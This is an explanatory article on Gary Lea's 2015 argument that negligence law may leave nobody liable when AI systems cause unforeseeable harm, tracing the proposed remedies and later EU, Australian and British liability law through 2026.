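# Gary Lea on legal liability when artificial intelligence causes harm

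## Lea's 2015 argument that negligence law could leave nobody liable

In *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (2015), a short essay for general readers, the lawyer and researcher Gary Lea argued that ordinary negligence law might one day fail people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Negligence law makes people pay for the harm their carelessness causes. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do, perhaps nobody would be liable in negligence for the injuries it caused. Legal writers call it a liability gap when someone suffers wrongful harm and no person is legally liable for it.

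Lea's earlier practice was in trade marks. According to his profile at Family Law, a British legal publishing site, he holds an LLB with honours, an LLM and an MPhil, advises clients on trade marks independently and does research at the Australian National University in Canberra. From 2010 to 2014 he consulted for Aruna, a Canberra firm of trade mark attorneys, and was an adjunct associate professor at the University of Canberra. When the essay came out, he was a visiting researcher in AI regulation at the Australian National University.

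The essay first appeared in August 2015 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The science news site Phys.org carried it on 17 August, the World Economic Forum republished it as *Who should we blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?*, and the Australian technology site iTnews ran it as an opinion piece. It is fewer than a thousand words long, and Lea called it an "outline" in a follow-up, *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*. Several steps in the reasoning are compressed or missing, so a reader has to fill them in from the law he was relying on.

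### What a negligence claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owed it. According to Thomson Reuters' summary for Australian law students, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage was reasonably foreseeable and so not too "remote". The damage must also be of a kind for which courts award compensation.

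Lea did not name a jurisdiction. New South Wales, the state that surrounds Canberra, has put much of the Australian law of negligence into a statute, whose wording is a convenient guide to what each element requires.

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care, which manufacturers did not always owe. The Tasmanian judge Peter Underwood recounted in *Negligence and Foreseeability* (1999) that until 1932 a manufacturer owed no duty to anyone outside the contract of sale, unless the article was dangerous in itself or the manufacturer knew it to be dangerous. A Mr Bates, whose bottle of ginger beer exploded, recovered nothing for that reason, although reasonable care would have revealed the danger. The rule changed with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Lord Atkin held that people owe a duty of care to anyone so closely and directly affected by their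 acts that they ought reasonably to have that person in mind. Anyone who sues the maker of a machine that somebody else bought depends on this principle.

Section 5B of New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* (2002) sets three conditions for breach. A person is not negligent in failing to take a precaution unless the risk was foreseeable (the person knew or ought to have known of it), the risk was not insignificant, and a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the precaution. To decide what a reasonable person would have done, a court weighs the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it and the social value of the activity. Under section 5I, nobody is liable in negligence for harm from a risk that reasonable care and skill could not have avoided.

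Causation requires that the negligence was a necessary condition of the harm and that it is appropriate for the defendant's liability to extend to that harm. The claimant always has the burden of proving any fact relevant to causation.

The New South Wales statute defines harm to include injury, property damage and economic loss. But courts have long resisted claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Underwood describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception in the 1960s for people who reasonably rely on careless advice. Courts still resist claims that fall outside such exceptions.

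Courts therefore use foreseeability in a negligence claim to decide whom the defendant should have had in mind, which risks called for precautions, and how far down the chain of consequences liability runs. Judges apply this standard after the event, and their view of what a reasonable person would foresee has changed. Underwood gives the example of a mother who saw her drowned child lifted from a ditch. In 1939 the High Court of Australia refused her claim for psychiatric injury because it held that a reasonable person would not have foreseen her shock. Decades later the House of Lords found such shock foreseeable in a woman who had been two miles away when her family's car crashed.

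Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not require proof of fault. Under product liability, manufacturers and suppliers are liable for harm caused by defective products, and in many countries this liability is strict.

### The tractor in the wrong field

In Lea's first case, which he described as near-future, Farmer A instructs a driverless tractor to drill seed in A's field, but the tractor drills it in Farmer B's field. B wants to sue for negligence. Lea assumes that A gave proper instructions and that there was nothing more A should have done, such as placing radio beacons at the field boundaries.

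Lea concludes that A is "probably not" liable, and this depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. A may well owe a duty of care to the farmer next door, but someone who has given the right instructions and has no further reasonable precaution to take has not breached that duty. The claim against A therefore fails at the second element, breach. The answer could change without the assumption about beacons, because if careful farmers who run driverless machinery mark their boundaries, a farmer who does not could be in breach.

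Lea thought the manufacturer was "possibly" liable. He expected complex argument over both the duty and the standard of care, including over what the relevant industry standards are and whether the manufacturer's specifications are appropriate in light of them. For example, the specification might let the tractor's position drift by some distance before it stops. If this tractor drifted further than that, B can argue that it didn't meet its maker's own specification. If it stayed within the limit and still crossed the boundary, B has to argue that the limit was too loose, most naturally by showing that other makers or an industry body require a tighter one. If there is no settled standard, B needs experts to say what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. The British law firm HCR Law is more confident than Lea about accidents. In *Agri-tech takes a leap forward in automation*, it expects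 the manufacturer to be liable for those caused by defects in design or functioning when farm equipment is operating autonomously.

Lea does not discuss causation in the tractor case, but B would also have to prove that the tractor went astray because of something the manufacturer carelessly did or failed to do. The evidence is likely to be in software that B cannot easily inspect.

Lea also raised, in a single sentence, the question of whether B's unwanted planting is damage to property or pure economic loss. The answer can determine whether a large sum is recoverable. As he wrote, a real dispute over an unwanted crop, which he did not cite, was going through the Australian courts. Steve Marsh, an organic farmer in Western Australia, lost the organic certification for about 70 per cent of his property after genetically modified canola from his neighbour Michael Baxter's farm got onto his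 land. He sought $85,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. At the trial, Baxter's side relied on the general rule that a person ordinarily owes no duty to avoid causing another economic loss, even if it is reasonably foreseeable. The Supreme Court of Western Australia (2014) transcript records counsel taking this rule from an earlier judgment. The trial judge, Justice Martin, rejected the negligence claim. According to Mondaq's *Marsh v Baxter*, he reasoned that the harm was exclusively financial, that the Marshes had proved no physical damage, and that a win for them in those circumstances would have had no precedent. Bunn and Douglas's *Breaking new ground?* singles out the decision for its narrow view of when pure economic loss is recoverable.

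So B could prove that the loss was entirely foreseeable and still lose the case. B's position is probably stronger than Marsh's, because a tractor that drills seed into the ground has physically altered the field and may have ruined whatever was growing there. But if the field was bare and the soil is unharmed, B's loss may be only the cost of clearing the crop and the delay to the next one, which a defendant would call purely financial. The law firm Russell Kennedy, in *Marsh v Baxter*, suggests where the line between physical and financial damage might fall for crops. The modified canola posed no risk of passing its genes to anything on Marsh's land. If it had passed them on, and his plants no longer counted as the same species or had the same traits, he could arguably have claimed physical damage.

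The case also bears on the standard of care. Justice Martin found that Baxter had not been negligent in growing or harvesting the canola. Baxter had followed an agronomist's advice to use swathing, a well-recognised method of cutting the crop and leaving it in rows before collecting it. A manufacturer that could show its engineering was equally conventional would have a similar answer to B.

Lea set nuisance and trespass aside "for ease and speed". Trespass to land covers direct entry without permission, and nuisance covers unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land. A real Farmer B would plead both, so the tractor case shows only the outcome in negligence, and B might do better on the other two claims. Marsh's nuisance claim failed, however. On 3 September 2015, less than three weeks after Lea's essay, the Western Australian Court of Appeal dismissed Marsh's appeal by two judges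 to one. Lederman and Mainland (2015), in *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour*, explain that the majority considered his organic farming an "abnormally sensitive" use of land, which could not enlarge his rights against his neighbours. Justice McLure, dissenting, would have found a nuisance because Baxter actually knew of the risk to the certification. The High Court later refused Marsh leave to appeal.

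Finally, Lea dropped his assumption that the tractor's manufacturer also wrote the software. He asked what would happen if an outside firm developed the AI system, or if the code came from several developers, but left both questions open. Each additional firm is another possible defendant, with its own standard of care and its own argument that the fault lay in someone else's component.

In New South Wales, the kind of loss also affects how much a claimant can recover from each wrongdoer. When several wrongdoers cause property damage or economic loss through lack of care, each is liable only for the share of the loss that the court thinks just, even if another is insolvent. If a court puts 60 per cent of the responsibility on the manufacturer and 40 per cent on a software developer that has gone out of business, Farmer B recovers 60 per cent and bears the rest. This rule does not apply to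 claims arising out of personal injury, where the claimant can generally recover the whole amount from any one of the wrongdoers.

### The robot that injures someone

The second case is set "perhaps only a decade or two" after the tractor's mistake. An advanced, fully autonomous robot accidentally injures or kills a person, and the law has not changed substantially since the first case.

This removes most of what made the tractor case untidy. Injury and death are the central kinds of harm for which negligence law provides compensation, so nobody will argue about pure economic loss. The rule that splits liability into shares does not apply. What stands in the victim's way is foreseeability, and Lea introduced the robot specifically to explain that issue. Set out in full, with the steps he left implicit, the inference runs like this:

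1. As AI systems move further from classical algorithms and hand-written code, they increasingly behave in ways that their creators did not foresee.
2. Some of this behaviour will be wholly unforeseeable: no reasonable person in the creators' position could have anticipated it.
3. If the behaviour was unforeseeable, so was the harm that resulted from it. (Implicit.)
4. A person is liable in negligence only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable.
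5. The creators are therefore not liable in negligence for that harm.
6. Nobody else involved, such as the robot's owner or user, was better placed to foresee it. (Implicit.)
7. If the law has not changed, nobody at all may be liable in negligence.

In the first step of his argument, Lea wrote only of systems moving away from "classical algorithms and coding", without using the word "learning". A later article on ANZ bluenotes, an Australian bank's news site, described the idea as systems that learn and change according to their inputs, which is the natural reading. Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules written by a programmer, a learning system derives its behaviour partly from data and may keep changing after its release.

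The second step of Lea's argument moves from "unforeseen" to "unforeseeable" behaviour, and the two terms differ in law. A developer who skips an obvious test and misses a fault has failed to foresee the behaviour, but that is no defence, because a risk is foreseeable if the developer ought to have known of it. Lea meant behaviour that even a careful developer would have had no reason to expect after running every reasonable test.

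Lea's essay cites the legal philosopher John Danaher (spelled "Donaher") and links to a July 2015 piece in h+ Magazine. The piece is most likely a version of Danaher's post *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, which H2O's open course book *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also dates to 2015. The post describes what Danaher calls the "foreseeability problem", drawing on Matthew Scherer's article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Scherer's example was C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. It surprised many researchers by finding that features of the supportive tissue around cancer cells predicted the course of the disease better than the cancer cells themselves did. Nobody was hurt, but Danaher wrote that if that kind of creativity became common in systems that could hurt people, the victims might not have ready access to compensation.

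The argument depends most on its third step. Lea writes that AI systems will display unforeseeable behaviours, and in the next sentence that foreseeability is a key ingredient of liability in negligence, without connecting the two. But the legal test is whether a risk of harm to people or their property was foreseeable. The argument therefore requires that a developer who could not have predicted what the robot would do also could not have predicted that it might injure someone in that sort of way. Objections to the argument have since centred on this premise.

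Even if every step of the argument holds, it applies only to negligence. Lea noted that many places already had strict liability for defective products. He proposed either replacing negligence with strict liability or creating a claims pool funded by the AI industry, and under either remedy victims would not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Danaher thought the problem "not particularly serious" because the law already had forms of liability that did not require foresight, and legislators or courts could extend them.

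## What Lea proposed, and his later writing to 2020

Lea's remedies take up only a few paragraphs of the essay. He first considered whether the injured person could sue the robot itself, then turned to strict liability and the claims pool. The rest is about safety rules that might prevent the injury.

### Suing the robot

If no person is liable for what a robot did, a legislature could make the robot liable instead. Lea noted that people were already discussing personhood and criminal liability for AI systems. A legal person can hold rights and duties, own property and appear in court as a defendant. Lea objected by repeating an old friend's question about whether AI systems would turn out like the law-abiding, conscientious robot in Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, which has "a hefty bank balance".

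An injured person most needs a defendant who can pay damages, so winning a case against a robot that owns nothing would be worthless. If suing the robot replaced suing its maker, the maker would also have less reason to build it carefully. Lea left aside whether anyone can sue an AI system at all and concluded that the law would probably have to turn back to manufacturers and developers.

A legislature could also require the robot to have money, an option Scherer mentions among several alternatives to his own scheme. AI systems would own assets and defend lawsuits much as companies do. Their owners and operators would be protected from suits over unintentional harm, unless the system had too little capital or a court found some other reason to hold them liable. Scherer also suggests a "minimum wage" for AI systems that perform discretionary tasks, high enough to cover the harm they are likely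 to cause. The money would still come from whoever owns or hires the machine, so in practice these people would be setting funds aside. Lea's objection holds for a robot with no assets, but it doesn't rule out personhood with a capital requirement.

### Strict liability or a claims pool

Under strict liability, the manufacturer or developer pays for the injury and recovers some of the cost by charging customers more. The firm has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, and to keep looking for dangers that a court would have excused it for missing under negligence law. It also has reason to sell fewer robots, or none, where the remaining risk is expensive. The victim still loses out if the firm is insolvent.

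Whether strict liability would close the gap depends on which kind Lea meant, and he did not specify. His only example was product liability. Someone who sues under it still has to prove that the product was defective, and a robot can hurt people without being defective. Many product liability laws also give manufacturers a development risk defence, which protects them if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer would have an obvious case for that defence if nobody could have foreseen the robot's behaviour. Only liability for any harm the robot causes, defective or not, would reliably compensate the person in Lea's second case.

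As an alternative, Lea proposed a no-fault fund that would compensate injured people without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Every firm in the AI industry would pay into it, whether or not its own product had hurt anyone. Victims would not have to work out which of several developers wrote the faulty code, and they could collect even if that developer had gone bankrupt.

If all firms contribute to the pool at the same rate, they have less incentive to prevent accidents. A firm that spends money on safety shares the savings with its competitors, and a careless firm passes most of the cost of its accidents on to them. The fund could charge firms according to their claims records, but it would then have to establish whose system caused each injury, which is much of the work that a no-fault scheme is supposed to avoid.

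Lea did not choose between strict liability and the pool. He also did not say who belongs to "the AI industry", how much the pool would pay, or whether victims would keep their right to sue.

He did not propose compulsory insurance either, though it would combine features of both. Each firm would remain liable for its own products, an insurer would ensure there was money to pay, and riskier products would presumably attract higher premiums. Scherer does list this option, under which manufacturers and operators would have to buy cover from approved insurers and the market would price the risk.

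### Certification and its link to liability

Lea called regulation and liability "two sides of the same safety/public welfare coin". Regulation is meant to make AI systems as safe as possible, and liability determines who must provide redress when something goes wrong anyway. He thought rigorous safety standards and certification would be "absolutely essential". Because few people outside AI research understood the field, he wanted expert committees set up as soon as possible to advise legislatures and governments.

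Lea expected the institutions to be hard to design. They would have to keep the standards up to date without stifling innovation or burdening firms unnecessarily. They would also have to take into account how much AI a country makes and imports, and perhaps provide for countries to recognise each other's certificates. Lea did not say who would pay. Developers would presumably pay for testing, and fees or taxes would fund the certifying body. Certification gives developers a reason to find faults before a product goes on sale, whereas a lawsuit comes after somebody has been hurt.

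The image of the coin leaves open how regulation and liability would affect each other. Suppose a certified robot injures someone. If certification protects the robot's maker in court, the maker has little reason to do more than the standards require. If the maker has to pay damages regardless, it has a reason to do more, but gains less from certification. Lea did not discuss this interaction, though Scherer built his whole proposal around it.

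Scherer posted his article on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, on 31 May 2015, eleven weeks before Phys.org carried Lea's essay. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published the article in spring 2016. Lea did not mention Scherer. The Danaher post Lea most likely meant, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried, covers only Scherer's reasons for thinking AI hard to regulate and leaves Scherer's proposal for another post. Danaher (2015), in *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, returned to the subject in November, too late for Lea's essay. Lea may therefore not have known the details of Scherer's scheme when he wrote.

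Lea also credited Danaher with the view that prompt and thoughtful work on regulation and liability could help to reduce existential risk. The version of the post on the IEET site does not contain that argument, and in it Danaher said he would not consider whether the risks from AI were worth taking seriously. Danaher proposed strict liability and also, unlike Lea, an extension of vicarious liability, under which one person is legally responsible for what another does, as employers are for their employees. Applied to AI, this would most naturally make the deployer (the person or firm that puts the system to use) liable, whereas Lea's remedies are all aimed at the developer's side.

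Under Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new American agency would certify AI systems as safe but would have no power to ban uncertified ones. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. Those who did would have to hand over their complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. A person injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Uncertified systems would be subject to strict liability, so an injured person could recover the full amount, without proving negligence, from any firm that had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That firm would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

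Scherer's proposal includes a fund much narrower than Lea's pool. Agency fees or Congress would finance it, and it would pay only people who had won a negligence case over a certified system and could not collect because every firm involved was insolvent. In the robot case, if the agency had certified the robot and no careful developer could have foreseen what it did, the victim could not prove negligence and would have no claim on the fund. The scheme therefore closes the liability gap only for uncertified systems. Certification would plausibly make such accidents rarer, but it would not help the people who are still injured. Lea's pool would compensate them, as would a strict liability rule that did not require proof of a defect.

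### A legal definition of artificial intelligence

Unlike ordinary negligence law, strict liability for AI systems, contributions from the AI industry and certification of AI products all require a rule about what counts as AI. In September 2015, in his second essay for The Conversation, Lea argued that laws and policies on AI "simply will not operate without" a definition. He took his examples from outside liability law, citing truthful use of the term "AI" in advertising and the treatment of automated weapons under the laws of war. He accepted that the law might eventually need several definitions, as it does for "goodwill".

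Lea hoped that "artificial" would be easy to define. It could mean not occurring in nature, or not in the same form, which would allow for AI made from modified biological material. "Intelligence" was harder, because philosophers disagree about consciousness, thought, free will and mind. Lea mentioned a 2014 meeting that the Russian technology billionaire Dmitry Volkov convened on a yacht, where leading philosophers reached no consensus on these matters. One of them, David Chalmers, thought agreement unlikely within a century.

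To get round this, Lea proposed that the law start from how most AI scientists and engineers use the word "intelligence", because a regulator's immediate concern is with what they produce and the risks those products pose to the public. He favoured the informal definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who count an agent as more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. Their definition does not use humans as the standard, and it covers learning, planning and problem solving because all of them help an agent to achieve goals. He also thought regulators could set objective tests of a specified ability in a specified environment.

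Lea saw two obstacles. The first concerned AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which would be the most intelligent possible under the formal version of the definition. That version scores an agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A real computer can only approximate AIXI because its time and memory are limited. AIXI also has no model of itself, although Lea noted that a recent variant might change this. The second obstacle was that a certifier has to test separate abilities, such as movement or communication, while the definition treats intelligence as general.

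The need to test separate abilities seems the more serious problem. A regulator can measure how well a machine performs a task without building AIXI. But a driverless tractor with very narrow abilities would score low on general intelligence and could still plant the wrong field. According to the IEET post, Scherer had already criticised goal-based definitions on similar grounds. They may include a simple stamping machine, since almost any machine can be described as pursuing a goal, and they may miss systems that are more dangerous because they behave irrationally. Danaher was less worried because the law already regulates vaguely defined things such as "energy" and "medicine". He preferred a broad definition in the statute and would let regulators decide what deserved their attention.

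*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) cites Lea as one of those who wanted a single legal definition, but overlooks his remark that several might be necessary. It argues that policy makers should define a regulation's scope by the specific risks they want to reduce rather than by using the term "AI", because existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements for a legal definition. Lea had come close to this view when he said that regulators care about products and their risks, but he then went back to looking for a general definition. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people working on legislation, likewise assumes that no single definition is correct and that the choice depends on context.

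### Remarks and publications from 2017 to 2020

Little of Lea's later work concerns liability. On 19 March 2017 he was a guest on *How Do We Regulate Robots?*, a 23-minute programme on the Sydney radio station 2SER that also covered who is to blame when robots go wrong. The other guests were the robotics researcher Teresa Vidal Calleja and Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg and vice-chair of its legal affairs committee.

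Later that year the journalist Drew Turney quoted him in an article for ANZ Bluenotes. Asked whether the industry could keep making sure that liability rested with users, Lea answered, "Within limits." He said developers and publishers would naturally work for the legal balance that suited them best, but the outcome would depend on circumstances, especially if a major incident involved AI. He pointed to a class action from early 2017 over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, in which the claimants alleged that safety features did not work.

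Others in the article thought the industry's position was stronger. Praful Krishna, who ran the AI company Coseer, said its contracts always included clauses freeing it from liability for its systems' inaccuracies. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, expected terms and conditions, warning labels and contracts to protect American firms for a very long time. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Farmer A might sign away claims against the tractor's manufacturer, while Farmer B and a passer-by injured by a robot have signed nothing. In Lea's two cases, these clauses mostly affect how the developer and the user share the cost of compensating the victim.

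ANZ Bluenotes also reported Lea's observation that some scholars, particularly in the United States, wanted to keep traditional negligence rules so that investment in AI would not slow. Their argument runs against his 2015 remedies, since strict liability and a levy would both raise the industry's costs. If Lea was right about unforeseeable behaviour, however, keeping negligence rules would leave injured people to bear the cost of the accidents.

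In 2018 Lea surveyed research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with two computer scientists at his university, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Hutter had co-written the definition Lea had favoured. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In the policy section, they conclude that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist, because governments rarely separated it from general AI policy, which consisted mainly of financial incentives and preliminary work on ethical, legal and social issues. The section mentions liability once, in a clause about two rounds of public consultation on the European Parliament's proposed civil liability framework for AI and robotics.

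Some of the section is relevant to Lea's earlier call for safety standards. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies and professional bodies also regulate, through guidelines and technical standards, and that the engineering association IEEE and the international standards organisations had already started work on AI. They also report the researcher Seth Baum's warning that external rules can backfire if AI researchers look for ways around them. Baum had more confidence in measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as social norms. In 2015, Lea had worried that rules might burden developers, but not that developers might evade them.

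The review also describes growing talk of an AI arms race between states, and Lea returned to the subject of races in his last known article on AI from these years. In *Constructivism and its risks in artificial intelligence*, published in the journal Prometheus, Lea (2020) uses "constructivism" for the social choices that go into AI beyond narrow engineering problems. According to the abstract, different approaches to rationality have produced different "tribes" of AI, and engineers have no universal model of rationality to rely on. He gives the example of chess, which he says reveals the biases of the people pursuing AI and is not an objective measure of intelligence. This is in some tension with his 2015 support for a definition of intelligence meant to apply to any agent. He also describes unstable and potentially dangerous races among research groups, corporations and states. The abstract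 covers the risks of developing AI but does not mention compensation for the people it harms.

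## Strict liability, compensation funds, insurance and certification since 2017

Eighteen months after Lea's essay, the European Parliament considered a similar list of remedies. Its resolution of 16 February 2017 changed no law but asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. Mady Delvaux, who had drafted the resolution, was a guest a month later on the same Sydney radio programme as Lea.

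Electronic personhood went no further. In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission concluded that it was unnecessary because the law could trace harm back to existing people and companies. In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (2023), the Swansea University law professors Soyer and Tettenborn object, much as Lea did, that a machine has no money of its own to pay compensation. They add that it cannot buy insurance. A company is also an artificial person, but detailed rules govern its capital and who may spend it. Soyer and Tettenborn think such rules would be incongruous for an algorithm.

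In October 2020 the Parliament approved an outline of a different scheme, which Soyer and Tettenborn summarise. Liability would be strict for "high-risk" applications, which a committee would help list. An application would qualify as high-risk if it had significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Lea's robot comes close to fitting that description. For most other AI, liability would depend on fault, but the defendant would have to disprove it.

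The Commission did not adopt this scheme. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, which are EU laws that set out what each member state's own law must achieve. One revised the rules on product liability, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the AI Liability Directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under specific conditions, presume causation. The claimant would still have had to establish fault, so the proposal would have done little for the victim of Lea's robot if everyone had been careful. It would have done more for someone like Farmer B, who may suspect a careless error in the tractor's software but cannot inspect it.

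The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US Vice President, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and that the proposal's prospects had looked better before then. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

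### The new Product Liability Directive

The product liability proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps strict liability for defective products.

Software now expressly counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the software's defects.

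A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for software defects and missing safety updates, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can still send updates. It can therefore be liable if its robot learns dangerous behaviour in the owner's home.

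The directive also makes it easier to prove claims that depend on evidence inside software. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, need only show that this is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

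Lea left open what would happen if an outside firm had written the tractor's software. Under the directive, both the tractor's manufacturer and the software firm can be liable, and the injured person can recover the whole sum from either. This is more generous to the claimant than the New South Wales rule for property damage, under which the claimant bears an insolvent wrongdoer's share. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so the disclaimers that AI companies described to ANZ Bluenotes in 2017 would not work against such a claim.

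The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU clarified in a correction that May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December to change their own laws, but not all are ready. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told readers of a technology site to expect the new rules for apps, software and AI systems on that day. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, and that five days before the deadline the government had still not put a bill before parliament. The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private firms. Until parliament acts, an Austrian injured by a new AI product would have to rely mainly on existing Austrian law.

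### Lea's two cases under strict product liability

Farmer B gains almost nothing from this. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes damage to property that they use only for professional purposes. That exclusion will usually cover a field on a commercial farm. If B's family also used the field privately, the claim could go ahead, because the directive covers property with mixed uses. B would still have to show that an unwanted crop counts as damage. Pure economic loss alone does not create liability under the directive.

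Australian law leads to the same result. The strict liability provisions of the Australian Consumer Law, the national consumer statute, cover damaged land only if it is of a kind that people ordinarily acquire for private use and the claimant used it, or meant to use it, privately. Other damaged goods must likewise be for personal or household use. In both places B must rely on negligence, or on the nuisance and trespass claims that Lea set aside, and in a negligence claim B has none of the directive's presumptions. The EU's AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, was aimed at negligence claims of this kind.

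The person injured by the robot is much better off. Both the EU directive and the Australian statute cover death and personal injury, and both define a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, regardless of what the developer foresaw. If the robot swung an arm into a visitor who was standing still, a court applying the directive could presume a defect from the obvious malfunction alone. The case would be harder if the visitor stepped suddenly into the robot's path and no robot could have stopped in time, because the robot may then have been as safe as people are entitled to expect.

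The directive keeps the development risk defence, so a manufacturer can still argue that a defect was unforeseeable. This defence is harder to establish than the absence of negligence. The manufacturer has the burden of proof and must show that existing knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. Showing that a reasonable firm would have missed it may not be enough. The relevant period also continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a test that would reveal a fault in a robot while the manufacturer can still update it, the manufacturer can no longer rely on the fault having been undiscoverable at the time of sale.

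Much will depend on how precisely a court describes the defect. If it is the unusual combination of inputs that made the robot swing its arm, the manufacturer may well prove that nobody could have found it. But the defence should fail if the court describes the defect as the lack of a dependable limit on how hard the robot can move near people, because engineers have long known to look for that. The 2019 expert group recommended denying manufacturers the defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, which would cover most systems that keep learning. The directive does not contain that limit, and courts have yet to interpret its new wording.

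Member states can depart from the defence by keeping existing laws that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or by introducing new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore remove the defence for household robots. Australia has its own version of the defence, which depends on the state of knowledge when the manufacturer supplied the goods. An Australian victim could therefore lose if the fault became discoverable a year after the sale and the manufacturer did nothing about it, unless that inaction was negligent.

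### Soyer and Tettenborn's alternative

Soyer and Tettenborn, writing about the law of England and Wales, agree with Lea that negligence law is poorly suited to AI. A claimant generally has to show that someone should have noticed a problem, but people increasingly use AI so that nobody has to watch. A claimant could therefore recover damages for an employee's mistake but not for the same mistake made by a computer.

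Their remedy depends on what the claimant has lost. For personal injury and death they propose strict liability, because such losses can be catastrophic and victims are less likely to have insurance. The claimant could sue both the business that uses the AI and the business that creates, supplies or controls it. The AI would have to be defective, meaning it failed to perform the function reasonably expected of it and so became likely, or more likely, to cause damage. Faults that the AI developed through later learning could count as defects.

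For property damage they would keep fault-based liability, since owners can readily insure a building or a vehicle and usually do. But they would redefine fault, so that a court would ask whether the AI's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it in comparable circumstances. If so, whoever was responsible for the AI would be liable, however careful they had been themselves. For pure economic loss they would keep the existing limits.

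Applying this to the tractor gives a result that Lea did not expect. A human driver who sowed seed in a neighbour's field would almost certainly be negligent. Farmer A uses the tractor in a business, so A would be liable for its mistake despite having given proper instructions, and B could also sue the supplier. B would still lose if a court classified the unwanted crop as a purely financial loss.

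For the robot's victim, the strict liability claim has the same weakness as the EU directive, because Soyer and Tettenborn would keep the development risk defence. They acknowledge that the defence is arguably "inimical to the entire idea of strict liability", but reason that AI developers should not be worse off than other manufacturers while it exists in ordinary product liability. Their comparison with a human decision-maker may do more to close Lea's gap. If a person who swung an arm into a bystander would have been careless, a court could find fault without asking whether the developer could have predicted the robot's movement. The comparison is harder to apply when a machine makes a mistake that no human would make, or does something that no human could do.

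### Insurance and compensation funds

Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which a legislature has guaranteed that victims are paid before anyone decides who was to blame. Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whose main liability provisions came into force in April 2021, the insurer of an automated vehicle is directly liable when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove fault or a defect. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

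This arrangement deals with unforeseeable behaviour better than product liability does. If the car did something nobody could have anticipated, the insurer still pays the victim, though the manufacturer may have a good defence when the insurer tries to recover the money. If that defence succeeds, motorists bear the cost through their premiums, whereas Lea's pool would have charged the AI industry. The rule was easy to add because motor insurance was already compulsory, but nobody has to insure a household robot. Soyer and Tettenborn considered compulsory cover for everyone who controls AI and rejected it, since the law does not generally require companies to insure against product liability. They made an exception for health care, where they expected most injuries.

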